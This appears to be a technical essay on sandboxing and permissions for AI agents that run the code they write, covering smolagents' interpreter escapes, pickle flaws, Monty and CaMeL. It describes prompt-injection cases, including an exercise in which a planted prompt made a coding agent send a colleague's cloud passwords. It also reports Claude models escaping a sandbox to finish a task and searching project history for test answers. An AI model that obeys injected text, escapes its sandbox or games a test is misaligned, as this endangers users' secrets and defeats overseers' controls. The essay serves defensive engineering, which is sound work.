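# Sandboxing and Permissions for Agents That Run the Code They Write

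## What changes when an agent acts by writing code

A sandbox limits what running code can read, change or contact. Web browsers run the scripts on web pages in sandboxes, and phones do much the same with apps, because a machine's owner has little reason to trust everyone whose code ends up on it. Sandboxes now have a new use with AI agents. Many agents act by writing short programs and having them run, sometimes on their user's computer and often before any human has read the code.

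An agent here is a large language model plus the software around it. The model on its own only produces text. Software called the agent loop sends the model the task, carries out whatever action the reply describes, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the whole layer around the model, including its tools, memory, sandboxes and permission rules.

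### Tool calls and code actions

The established way to let a model act is the tool call. A developer writes functions and gives the model a description of each. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the process into five steps. The application sends the model a request with the list of tools. The model replies with the name of one tool and its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The application runs the function, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call. The model never runs anything itself, and the application decides what to do with each call.

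With a code action, the model writes a program and the agent loop runs it as the next step. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this under the name CodeAct. A program can store a result, pass it to another function, and repeat the same work over a hundred items, while an agent using JSON has to make a new request each time. A program can also use existing software packages, and when it fails, the error message helps the model fix it. Models are also trained on a great deal of code.

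Writing code helped mainly on longer tasks. On tasks that needed a single call, code roughly matched or beat the alternatives for most of the 17 models tested. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74% of the time with code and 52% with JSON. It also took about two fewer turns per task with code.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compared code with JSON tool calls on 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Code matched or beat JSON on 11 of them, but its average across all 14 was slightly lower, 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models kept writing line breaks in a form that Python rejects. The functions in the test only echoed their arguments, so the test measured whether models could write correct calls but showed little about whether they could use the results.

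Developers are often drawn to this approach because it can lower costs. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes an agent that checks whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With separate tool calls, the model has to run 20 times and read thousands of expense lines. One script can do all the lookups and return only the names of employees who overspent. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, this method cut billed input by roughly 38% with no loss of accuracy. On customer-service tasks with one or two calls per turn, it cost about 8% more and brought no benefit.

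### Three refunds and one loop

Suppose a shop asks an agent to pay every customer whose refund is overdue, and three customers qualify. With tool calls, the agent produces three requests:

```
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"customer": "1041", "amount": 40.00}}
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"customer": "2207", "amount": 18.50}}
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"customer": "3310", "amount": 62.00}}
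```

A person can check each name and amount against the shop's records before any money moves. With a code action, the agent might write this instead:

```python
for r in list_returns(received=True):
    if r.days_waiting > 14:
        issue_refund(r.customer, r.price - r.already_paid)
```

The program doesn't list any customers or amounts; it reads both from the database as the loop runs. The approver can see the rule for issuing refunds but has to guess which payments it will produce. The same three lines might pay thousands of people if someone imported last year's returns overnight. If the price column is in cents and the refund function takes dollars, every payment will be a hundred times too large.

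Seeing the rule is still useful, because someone who approves three separate requests can't tell from them why the agent chose these customers or whether it missed a fourth. But approving the rule commits the shop to payments that nobody has looked at.

One compromise is to use code for only part of the job. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends code for gathering and filtering data, and direct tool calls by default for "writes or approval-sensitive actions". The refund agent would use a program to find the overdue customers, then request each payment with a separate tool call. This works well for three refunds but helps less with three thousand, or with a coding agent whose ordinary work is running commands and changing files.

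Someone can grant permission in three ways: by approving the program text before it runs, by approving each call as it happens, or by setting a boundary in advance.

### Reading the program before it runs

A person or a scanner can review a program's text before the program runs, so refusing to run it leaves nothing to undo. The scanner can be a set of fixed rules or another model that looks for danger.

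No scanner can be right about every program, however. If one could always tell whether a program would issue a refund, a programmer could write a program that runs the scanner on its own code, issues a refund if the answer is "no", and stops without issuing one if the answer is "yes". The scanner would be wrong either way. This argument is related to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt.

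A cautious scanner can work within that result by rejecting any program it can't settle. A more common problem is that much of what a program does depends on things outside its text. Dunkel (2026) points out in *DADL* that arbitrary code can build the address of a web request while it runs, from its inputs or from a remote server's reply. Dunkel proposes a restricted format for describing web services that lets a reviewer list every address a tool could contact. Even then, which addresses a run will use, and how often, depends on the data. For the shop, such a review could establish that the program can reach only the refund service, but not how many refunds it will issue.

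The format of an action can also change how scanners judge it. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote JSON tool calls as Python or shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) that had the same effect, and tested them on 11 guards, which are models that judge whether an action is safe. The judgments of guards built on leading general-purpose models barely changed. Four of the five specialized guards were far more likely to judge shell commands unsafe, and blocked between a third and nine tenths of the harmless ones. A guard's good score on JSON is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with an agent that writes code.

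### Checking each call as it happens

The second option is to let the program start and check it whenever it tries to do something that matters. By then the loop has computed its values, and the approver can see "customer 1041, $40.00" again. This requires that the code affect the outside world only through host functions, which are functions outside the sandbox that it has permission to call. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes such a system, which can stop at a call, show a person the method and its arguments, and continue after approval. The passwords for the outside services stay outside the sandbox.

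*LACUNA* (2026) objects that sandboxes that enforce their rules only at run time can leave a job half done. If the shop's program pays two customers and a check blocks the third payment, the program may stop before it has recorded the first two, and a second attempt could pay those customers again. *LACUNA* proposes checking the generated program in advance, so that a forbidden one never starts.

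The number of questions is also a problem. A loop over three thousand customers can produce three thousand questions, and people who must answer that many soon stop reading them. An application can answer most of them by rule, for instance by allowing any refund below $100 to a customer on the overdue list. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) expresses such a rule as a permission, which is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect and φ is a test on the arguments. The permission covers a proposed call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments pass φ. In the refund example, *e* would be "refund" and φ would be "the customer is on the list and the amount is below $100". The harness holds these permissions, and the model can't grant itself new ones.

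A rule of this kind applies only to the call itself, leaving the sandbox to restrict what the call does once it runs. For example, an agent with permission to run a project's tests can run whatever code the test files contain.

### The powers a program inherits

How the operating system treats a running program determines whether there is any call to check. The *kernel*, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. A *process* is a running instance of a program, with its own memory. A process can calculate freely within that memory, but to open a file, start another program or use the network, it must make a *system call*, a request to the kernel. A *file permission* is a rule about which accounts may read, change or run a file, and the kernel applies it when a process tries to open that file. A *network proxy* is a program that passes traffic between a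 process and the network, and can refuse some of it.

When a process tries to open a file, an ordinary operating system checks whose account the process runs under, but not what the program is for or who wrote it. Security researchers call the resulting powers *ambient authority*. A program has them merely because of the account or process it runs under, and uses them just by naming the thing it wants. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that systems group processes under user accounts because administrators can keep an up-to-date list of people, but processes come and go too quickly to list.

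That was tolerable while people mostly chose the programs they ran. Suppose the refund program runs in a plain Python interpreter under the account of someone in the shop's finance department. It can open the payroll file, read saved passwords and send email, because that person can. With tool calls, the model could use only the functions on the developer's list. Code gives it many routes besides `issue_refund`, and a check on that function wouldn't stop a program that goes straight to the bank's website with a saved password.

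*AgentCap* (2026) argues that ambient authority turns a model's failure to follow instructions into a security breach. When a model misreads its task, the damage depends on what its program has the power to do.

### A boundary fixed in advance

The third option is to limit beforehand what the agent's programs can reach, so that nobody has to predict what a particular program will do. The shop might run the code under a separate account with read-only access to the returns database and no network connection except to the refund service. It might also set the refund service to reject any payment above $100 and any payment after the twentieth in a day.

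Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses the term *blast radius* for the damage an agent could do if it went wrong. Anthropic argues that better models and safeguards make a failure less likely, but wider access increases the possible damage, so the engineering task is to cap that damage. In the shop, the cap on wrongful payments is 20 times $100, or $2,000 a day. A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak out of it, whatever causes the failure.

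A boundary doesn't check whether the actions it allows are correct, so twenty refunds of $99 to the wrong people would pass. It also has to leave room for tasks that its designer didn't foresee, so designers tend to make it permissive. The protection it provides depends on how well it is built, including whether the agent's code shares a kernel with the machine the boundary is supposed to protect.

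Products therefore tend to combine the three. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, finds four layers in OpenAI's Codex: written rules about commands, checks at set points in the agent loop, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin. A user may direct the agent to do harm, either maliciously or carelessly, for example by running a destructive command without understanding it. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Or an outsider may attack the agent through the files, tools and network connections it uses.

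A model can misbehave without being hostile. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

The typical outside attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions where a model will read them, intending the model to follow them. It works because a model receives everything as text. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes user requests, documents and tool results as entering one shared channel with equal influence, though they deserve very different amounts of trust. In the shop, a customer could write in the "reason for return" box that this account is owed $900, and an agent that reads the box may treat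 that as an instruction.

Code actions can both reduce and increase the risk from prompt injection. A loop can process thousands of return forms without the model reading them, and text that never reaches the model can't mislead it. But if an injection succeeds, the attacker can influence a whole program. Dunkel notes that each call in such a program can still face its usual check, but the attacker has a wider choice of which calls to combine and in what order. A list of approved tool names is then poor protection, since every step may use an approved tool.

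Training gives partial protection. On a benchmark of such attacks from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Those figures are weak evidence about cases where the malicious text comes from the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included an instruction, placed among routine setup steps, to send the colleague's cloud passwords to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

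The defenses inside the model had relied on the assumption that users want what they type. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by denying the agent access to the password file and blocking the outgoing message.

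## smolagents: restricting the Python interpreter

Developers can fix a boundary in advance by running the agent's code in a version of Python that leaves out the dangerous parts. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, does this in smolagents, a small open-source library for building agents, first released in December 2024. The library's `CodeAgent` writes its actions in Python. By default, a restricted interpreter that Hugging Face wrote, called `LocalPythonExecutor`, runs them on the developer's machine, in the same process as the agent loop.

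The developer grants permission once, before the model writes any code, by choosing which modules and functions the interpreter will accept. After that, nobody has to read or approve the programs. This is convenient, but its safety depends on the interpreter's checks, which researchers have bypassed several times. Hugging Face's current reference, *Python code executors*, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox".

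### How the interpreter runs a program

Ordinary Python translates a program into simple instructions and carries them out. `LocalPythonExecutor` first parses the program into an *abstract syntax tree*, which represents each operation as a node with its parts below it. The test in the shop's refund program, `r.days_waiting > 14`, becomes a small tree:

```
comparison: greater than
├── attribute: days_waiting
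│   └── name: r
└── constant: 14
```

The interpreter then works through the tree node by node. Here it looks up `r`, fetches its `days_waiting` value and compares that with 14. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's security tutorial, explains that any operation the interpreter doesn't define raises an error. Because it evaluates one node at a time, the interpreter can also apply a check at each one.

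The interpreter's strictest check is on imports. It blocks every *module*, a file or package of ready-made code, that isn't on an allowlist. *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025) lists the eleven default entries, which include `math`, `statistics`, `datetime` and `random`. The default list leaves out `os`, the module for working with files and running system commands.

Other checks cover what a program can reach without importing anything. Python's *built-in* functions are always available, and some are dangerous, such as `exec`, which runs text as code. In early 2025 Hugging Face added a check on the values that operations return. It allows numbers, strings and lists but raises an error for `exec` and for modules such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs. The interpreter also restricts special attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores.

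Finally, the interpreter limits how much a program can do. A `while` loop stops after a million iterations, and the cap on all elementary operations is ten million, according to *python executor*, a program hosted on Hugging Face that builds on the library. By default the interpreter keeps at most 50,000 characters of printed output, and Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* lists a time limit of 30 seconds.

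### One program that runs and one that doesn't

Suppose the shop's agent wants to know how long a typical customer has been waiting for a refund. It writes this:

```python
import statistics

waits = [r.days_waiting for r in list_returns(received=True)]
print(statistics.median(waits))
```

The code is valid Python, so the parser produces a tree. The first node imports `statistics`, which is on the list. Next the interpreter looks up `list_returns` and finds a host function that the developer supplied. `days_waiting` is an ordinary attribute and the median is a number, so both pass. The interpreter captures the printed text, and the agent loop sends it to the model. The interpreter also keeps the variable `waits` so the agent's next program can use it.

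The agent then decides to look for an old spreadsheet on the disk:

```python
import os

print(os.listdir("returns"))
```

This is valid Python too, so the parser accepts it. But the interpreter stops at the first node because `os` isn't on the list, and the second line never runs. The error message names the refused module and lists the permitted ones, so the model can try something else.

The interpreter needs a separate check to stop a program from reaching a forbidden module through a permitted one. Hugging Face's tutorial gives the example of `random`, a permitted module that uses `os` and keeps a reference to it that other code can find. The interpreter allows the import of `random`, but raises an error if the program then tries to use `os` through `random`.

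Because these checks happen during the run, a refusal can leave a job half done, as *LACUNA* warns.

### Why Python is hard to restrict from inside

Python lets a running program examine itself, which is useful for testing and debugging. Every value is an object, and objects link to other objects. A string links to its type, a type links to related types, and a function links to the variables of the module that defined it. Many of these links are special attributes with double underscores in their names, called *dunder* attributes, such as `__class__`, which leads from a value to its type. A program can follow these links from a harmless string to something that opens files.

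Modules cause the same problem. People who write Python modules assume that users already have full access to the machine, so they have no reason to hide what a module imports. Allowing one module can therefore expose others that the agent's developer never considered.

The interpreter also checks only the code that the model wrote. When the shop's program calls `statistics.median`, ordinary Python runs that function, and the interpreter handles only the arguments and the result. A library such as `numpy`, which does fast arithmetic on large tables, is mostly compiled C code, which has no Python syntax tree for the interpreter to walk through. The cap on operations also doesn't count the work done inside a library function, so a call counts the same however long it takes.

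If a mistake in any of these restrictions gives a program access to even one unrestricted function, the program can use all the ambient authority of the agent loop's own process.

### rexec and pysandbox

Python's developers once tried to solve this themselves with two standard library modules, `rexec` (for "restricted execution") and its companion `Bastion`. According to O'Reilly's *Restricted Execution*, a trusted program prepared a separate environment with its own built-in functions, and Python hid certain internal attributes from code running there. The developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3, in 2003, because of security holes they couldn't readily fix, and left them out of Python 3.

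Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again with pysandbox, which used the standard interpreter, CPython, and hid the dangerous functions from untrusted code. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) explains why he gave up after three years. Someone found the first hole three months after version 1.0, and fixing it meant forbidding common operations such as deleting an entry from a Python dictionary. Someone else soon found another way to make the same change. Later, a public security challenge exposed two more holes in less than a day.

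One of those holes came from an error message. When Python can't parse a line of code, it prints the line, and an attacker could use this to read files that the sandbox was supposed to protect. Stinner had blocked the usual ways of opening a file, but nobody had thought of using error messages to read one. He took this as proof that a sandbox inside CPython couldn't work. Its security depended on all of Python's core, including more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere in it could let an attacker escape.

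The restrictions had also made pysandbox nearly useless. Stinner judged that it couldn't handle anything much more complex than a line of arithmetic. The same can happen to any restricted interpreter, because each security fix tends to remove a feature that legitimate programs need.

smolagents has a better starting point than pysandbox. It evaluates the model's code itself, so it can refuse any operation that its authors haven't defined. Stinner (2012), in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, had described pysandbox as mostly a denylist, in which any omission would be a vulnerability. But smolagents still gives the program real Python objects and real Python modules, with all their links. When another programmer proposed a sandbox in 2016 that analyzed the syntax tree and replaced the function for fetching attributes, Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, replied that this was "not enough" and found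 ways around it.

He advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. PyPy, another implementation of Python, had a version with a similar design. Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, notes that this version sends every request for system access through a host application in a separate process. Monty, an interpreter built for agents, also starts without access to the host.

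### The escapes of 2025 and 2026

A security researcher found a way to escape `LocalPythonExecutor` in smolagents version 1.14.0. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of software flaws, lists it as CVE-2025-5120. According to *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attackers could misuse permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host.

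The security company Miggo traced the cause by studying the fix. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-5120*, the interpreter gave programs some powerful built-in functions without any protection around them, and relied on checking the value that an expression produced. If one permitted function called another internally, the second call could fetch a forbidden module and use it. The expression still passed the check as long as its final result was harmless, such as a list.

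Hugging Face replaced that check with a wrapper around the functions themselves. The wrapper examines the result of each call, including calls from other functions. The fix came out in version 1.17.0, released on May 27, 2025, according to piwheels' *smolagents*, a list of the library's releases. The public record appeared two months later, so developers who had kept the library up to date already had the fix.

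Databases give the flaw different severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The CVE record, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), gives 7.6, or "high". The score is 9.9 in the Python community's advisory database, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) shows, and 10 in GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025). NVD listed no score of its own.

The scores differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about the attack. The 7.6 is for an attack that requires a user to take part and does damage only within the security domain of the flawed component, while GitLab's 10 is for one that requires no user and does damage beyond that domain. A sandbox escape would normally count as reaching beyond the domain, so the lower score is easier to defend if the interpreter was never a real boundary.

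In CVE-2025-9959, the interpreter checked some dunder attributes but not all. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) lists every version before 1.21.0 as affected, with a score of 7.6 from the CVE record. Hugging Face released 1.21.0 in August 2025. According to Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025), the fix blocks every dunder method that isn't on an allowlist. When Hugging Face announced the change, it warned that the executor was "still, not fully isolated" and that untrusted code should run in a remote one.

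The warning proved justified in March 2026, when NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded that the repair was incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0. The gaps were in the parts of the interpreter that handle function calls, `with` statements and assignments such as `x += 1`. In all three, Python can call dunder methods that the program never names, which may be why the repair was incomplete. A working attack was already public, and Hugging Face had not replied to the people who reported the flaw.

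Scores for this flaw are even further apart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives 2.1 under the newest version of the scoring system and 6.3 under an older one. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from a security company, gives 10 under the older one. A developer would do better to ask whether untrusted text can reach the agent, and what the account running it can do, than to rely on these scores.

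Untrusted text can cause these attacks even when the model isn't malicious. In the 2025 tutorial, Hugging Face wrote that targeted attacks of this kind would require a "supply chain attack", in which someone tampers with the model before the developer gets it. But the attack described in the record for CVE-2025-9959 requires only a prompt injection, which can work on an ordinary model.

### Import lists that allow too much

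A developer can also undo the protection without any bug in the interpreter. Eleven modules aren't enough for many tasks, so `CodeAgent` has a setting, `additional_authorized_imports`, that adds modules to the allowlist. Adding `os` or `subprocess` is obviously dangerous, but Williams, of the security company NCC Group, warns about modules that look harmless.

Williams's example came from Hugging Face's own course on agents, which more than 100,000 people had signed up for. One lesson let an agent use `numpy`, `pandas`, `json` and three other packages for working with maps and charts. `pandas`, a popular library for handling tables, can read and write files, so an agent allowed to use it can read and change files even though the interpreter blocks the usual function for opening them.

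Williams tested this by asking an agent with the same import list to read program files from the disk and create a new one. The requests worked, though not every time. If an attacker can change the agent's own source files this way, the new code will later run without restrictions. The test script was set to use GPT-4o mini, an ordinary commercial model. Williams gave the agent its instructions directly, as a user would, so the test shows what the imports make possible, but not how often an injection hidden in a document would succeed.

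LlamaIndex, another agent library, had made the same mistake a year earlier. It limited generated code to nine modules, three from Python's standard library and six large third-party packages such as `pandas`, `scipy` and `matplotlib`. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) called the list a substantial security risk and scored the flaw at 7.8.

Network access raises similar problems. `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, isn't on the default list, but developers often want it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026) records a flaw in smolagents 1.24.0 that could let an attacker use `requests` for *server-side request forgery*, which means making the host send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach from outside, such as a company's internal services. Its severity score is 6.3, or "medium". Blocking `os` doesn't prevent this attack, because it uses only the normal functions of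 `requests`.

It isn't always clear whether an entry on the list covers a package's submodules. The notes for version 1.13.0, which Safety's *Smolagents* reproduces, mention an internal debate about whether permission for `numpy` should extend to all of its submodules, and that release allowed them. According to a later edition of Hugging Face's tutorial, each submodule needs separate permission unless the developer writes `numpy.*` to allow them all. The stricter rule makes the list more precise, but someone still has to know what each package can do.

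Williams recommends writing a narrow host function instead of adding a general library. If the shop's agent needs last year's returns, the developer can provide `load_returns(year)`, which reads one known file. The agent gets the data without gaining permission to open other files, and the developer has only a few lines to check.

### Results from a remote sandbox

Hugging Face recommends a remote executor for code that a developer doesn't trust. The agent loop stays where it is but sends each program to a container or virtual machine, which runs it and returns the result. In an early edition of the tutorial, Hugging Face claimed that E2B, one such service, made it "impossible for the code to affect your local environment".

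However, the result still had to be sent back. To send an object from one process to another, a program must turn it into a series of bytes and rebuild it on the other side. Python's standard format for this, *pickle*, can handle many kinds of objects because it stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can import modules and call functions. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, used pickle to load saved models. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* called this "inherently unsafe" and announced a safer default.

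smolagents used pickle for results from its remote executors. The design treated whatever came out of the sandbox as plain data. But the code in the sandbox could decide what to send, and the host would carry out the instructions while rebuilding the object. An attacker could therefore run code on the host without breaking through the container or virtual machine at all, and stronger isolation there wouldn't have helped.

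The repair took a long time. The bug-bounty site huntr lists a June 2025 report about unsafe pickle loading as "informative", a label for reports that don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability. In December, researchers at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported the problem again. A bounty program rejected their report as out of scope, and Hugging Face closed it as a duplicate. The researchers then published *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), whose only advice was to restrict interaction with the product.

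The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-14931, and the Python advisory database gives it a severity score of 10 (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-543*, 2026). Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.25.0, released in May 2026. According to Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), the new version labels each message as safe or pickled, rejects older unlabeled messages, and turns pickle off by default.

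Results now travel as JSON, which holds data but no instructions to run. If an object has no safe JSON form, the executor raises an error, so a program may have to convert its result into numbers and text first. Developers can turn pickle back on with the `allow_pickle` setting. Hugging Face advises doing so only if they "fully trust the execution environment", but developers who chose a sandbox because the code might be hostile rarely do.

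### What the restrictions are still good for

Hugging Face has weakened its claims about the interpreter's security over time. The early tutorial described the interpreter as "designed for security". By version 1.13.0, in April 2025, the company called it a "first layer" that wasn't watertight, and now it says the interpreter isn't a security sandbox. It also reported using the interpreter in many projects without seeing any damage. That is reasonable evidence about the ordinary mistakes of well-behaved models, but little evidence of what an attacker could do.

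The restrictions help against ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to be worth stopping. The caps end a loop that would otherwise run forever, and the import list blocks a model that tries to run a system command when a calculation would do. Some mistakes still get through. Hugging Face gives the example of an agent with permission to use Pillow, an image library, that fills the disk by saving thousands of pictures. The interpreter allows every operation in that program, and ten thousand loop iterations are well below the cap.

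The refusals are also useful feedback. *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010) quotes a participant in a 2010 discussion of pysandbox who suggested that a sandbox inside Python mostly shows programmers what they may do, while the operating system provides the real security. An agent can use that kind of feedback when it writes its next program.

Williams would use the local executor during development and move to a container or a remote service for production. The restricted interpreter suits short programs that do some arithmetic and call a few carefully written host functions, on a machine where an escape would do little harm. The shop's refund program is of this kind, since it needs no imports, but an agent that reads customers' return forms is open to prompt injection. The interpreter also has no rule about refunds, so `issue_refund` or the payment service behind it must still enforce the limits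 on amounts and daily payments.

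## Monty: an interpreter that can reach only what it is given

smolagents gives a program real Python objects and then tries to block the dangerous ones. Monty leaves the dangerous parts out. Pydantic, a company known for a Python library that checks data, wrote this interpreter from scratch in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and published it in early 2026. A program in Monty can do arithmetic, sort lists and run loops, but it can't open a file or contact a server until the developer supplies a way to do so.

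The developer therefore grants permission by choosing which host functions the program can call. Monty also pauses the program at each of these calls, so the call can be allowed or blocked by a person or a rule based on its arguments.

### How Monty runs a program

Monty parses the program into a syntax tree, as smolagents does. It then compiles the tree into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions such as "add these two numbers" or "jump back to the start of the loop", and runs the instructions itself. According to *monty 0.0.21*, Pydantic's documentation for a version from August 2026, none of this relies on CPython or any C library.

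Like Monty, ordinary Python compiles programs to bytecode, but its instructions can end up calling C functions that open files or start other programs. Monty's instructions can't call any compiled code outside the interpreter. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter contains no operation for accessing files or the network, rather than containing one and blocking it. A program that follows the links from one object to the next will never reach a function that opens files.

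The agent in the smolagents example tried to `import os`, and the interpreter blocked it. Monty allows that import because it has its own small `os` module. But if the program tries to read an environment variable, a setting that often holds a password, Monty stops and passes the request to the host. The program gets a value only if the developer has arranged for one.

Host functions work the same way. When the shop's program reaches `list_returns`, a name it never defined, Monty suspends the program. The host looks the name up in the developer's list, runs the real function and sends back the result. A developer can also share a folder, read-only if that is enough, or an object with a chosen set of attributes. For the refund program, each return record might expose the customer number, the price, the amount already paid and the days waiting, but not the customer's home address.

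A Monty program starts with access to nothing, with two small exceptions. By default, it can read the clock, and the operating system supplies the starting value for its random numbers. A developer can set both to fixed values.

### The refund program, one call at a time

The shop's three-line loop can run in Monty without changes. The developer writes the host's side, which might look like this in simplified form:

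```python
step = session.feed_start(program, external_lookup=tools)

while not isinstance(step, MontyComplete):
    is_refund = (isinstance(step, FunctionSnapshot)
                 and step.function_name == "issue_refund")
    if is_refund and not approve(step.args):
        step = step.resume({"exception": RuntimeError("refused")})
    else:
        step = step.resume_auto()
```

`feed_start` runs the program until its first request to the host. `resume_auto` uses the developer's list of functions to answer that request, then runs the program until the next one. The call to `list_returns` runs without approval. When the loop finds the first overdue customer, it stops with the function name `issue_refund` and the arguments `"1041"` and `40.0`, and `approve` passes these to a person or a rule before any money moves. If the refund is approved, the host pays it and the loop continues to customer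 2207.

The approver sees the actual customer and amount, as with a separate tool call. If the price column is in cents, the first request will be for 4,000 instead of 40, and an approver who compares it with the shop's records can stop it. The approver can also read the program to see why it selected this customer.

A refusal reaches the program as an ordinary Python error. Pydantic's *Host Functions* shows that the program can catch such an error and continue, so a loop that does this could skip the refused customer and refund the others. A loop that doesn't catch the error stops there with the earlier refunds already paid, which is the half-finished job that *LACUNA* warns about.

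Monty catches some errors before the program runs, so they don't stop it partway through. It rejects certain kinds of Python statement, and it can also check types by comparing the program with a description of each host function. A misspelled attribute or a missing argument is then found before the first refund is paid instead of after the second. But type checking can't detect in advance that a person will refuse the third refund.

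Stopping at every call doesn't reduce the number of calls, so three thousand overdue customers still mean three thousand requests. The host can answer most of them with a rule such as the $100 limit. Alternatively, `issue_refund` can be replaced with a host function that takes the whole list of payments. The approver then gets one request with a table of names, amounts and a total, and can sort the table to find the largest payments.

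Monty has a setting that lets a program continue while the host is still working on certain calls. It is on by default for remote use, where it saves time because the program and host are on different machines. Pydantic warns that the host then can't stop the program at those calls. `feed_start`, which the example uses, always pauses the program at a call.

### Saving a program that is waiting

An approver may not answer until the next morning. Monty can save a suspended program as a *snapshot*, a series of bytes that holds its variables and its place in the code, and continue it later on another machine. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that this works because the sandbox holds no open files, network connections or threads, so everything needed to resume the program is in the interpreter's own memory. Pydantic says a snapshot takes a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a small virtual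 machine. At that size, a thousand waiting refund programs would take up a few megabytes.

If the host saves a snapshot of a program while carrying out one of its calls, the restored program requests the same call again, and the host runs it a second time. If the call issues a refund, the customer is paid twice. Pydantic advises developers to make such functions *idempotent*, so that repeating a call has no further effect. The shop could give each refund a reference number and have the payment service ignore any number it has already processed.

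A snapshot also preserves old data. The loop fetched its list of returns before it stopped, so if a colleague refunds customer 2207 by hand in the evening, the saved program will still request that refund in the morning. The refund function has to check the current record before it pays.

The host must also trust the snapshot. Monty doesn't check who produced it, and a restored program brings back its own resource limits and can call host functions. Someone who can edit the database of waiting programs might therefore change what happens after approval. Pydantic recommends keeping snapshots in trusted storage or signing them cryptographically. A snapshot can also become unusable after an upgrade, since Pydantic requires the same interpreter version to save and restore it.

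### Limits on time and memory

A program that can't reach anything can still run forever or fill the computer's memory. Monty limits execution time, memory and the number of times a program can pause to request something from the host. For a public test of the sandbox in August 2026, Pydantic's *Hack Monty* lists per-session limits of 10 MiB of memory, five seconds of execution and 20 seconds in total. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, the programmer Willison (2026) had a coding agent examine a release from May, and the release's limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised.

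The execution clock stops while a program waits for the host, so a program waiting overnight for approval doesn't run out of time. The number of stops has its own limit, because a program could otherwise keep retrying a refused call while using almost none of its allotted time.

The time limits also restart with each new program in a session, and only the host can cap the total time across programs. Developers have to turn on some protections themselves. For example, the local version sets no deadline by default for a stuck interpreter to respond.

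### Every host function is a permission

Monty controls which functions a program can call, but not what those functions do. A host function runs in the developer's process, with all of that process's permissions. Pydantic contrasts `read_customer(id)`, which is a tool, with `read_file(path)`, which gives the program access to the file system. A developer who adds the second restores the access that Monty left out, and the arguments now come from code that nobody reviewed.

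The same choice arises with refunds. `issue_refund(customer, amount)` lets the program pick any amount, so the host has to check it. `refund_overdue_return(return_id)` could look up the price, subtract earlier payments and confirm that the return is more than 14 days old. The program could then choose only which return to refund. The model couldn't confuse cents with dollars, though the developer still could.

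Narrow functions are less useful for open-ended work, and Pydantic's own demonstration uses broader ones. Its agent collects prices from the websites of AI companies by writing programs that can call `open_page(url)`, which loads an address in a real browser, and `beautiful_soup`, which searches the page's HTML. Pydantic's current security documentation warns that a function that takes an address and fetches it gives the program unrestricted network access. Without further checks on `open_page`, an injected instruction could cause the program to send data out by putting it in a web address.

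### Where a value came from

Suppose the shop adds a host function, `send_receipt(address, text)`, and a customer writes in the "reason for return" box that receipts should go to a different email address. The agent's program passes that address to the function. When Monty pauses at the call, the host receives an ordinary email address and an ordinary message. The arguments don't show whether the address came from the customer database or from a box where anyone can type anything.

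Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 for this problem. It uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The other reads untrusted text, such as the return form, and can extract a value from it, but can't call any tools. In the shop's case, the program might contain these lines:

```python
address = extract(form.reason, "email address")
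send_receipt(address, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

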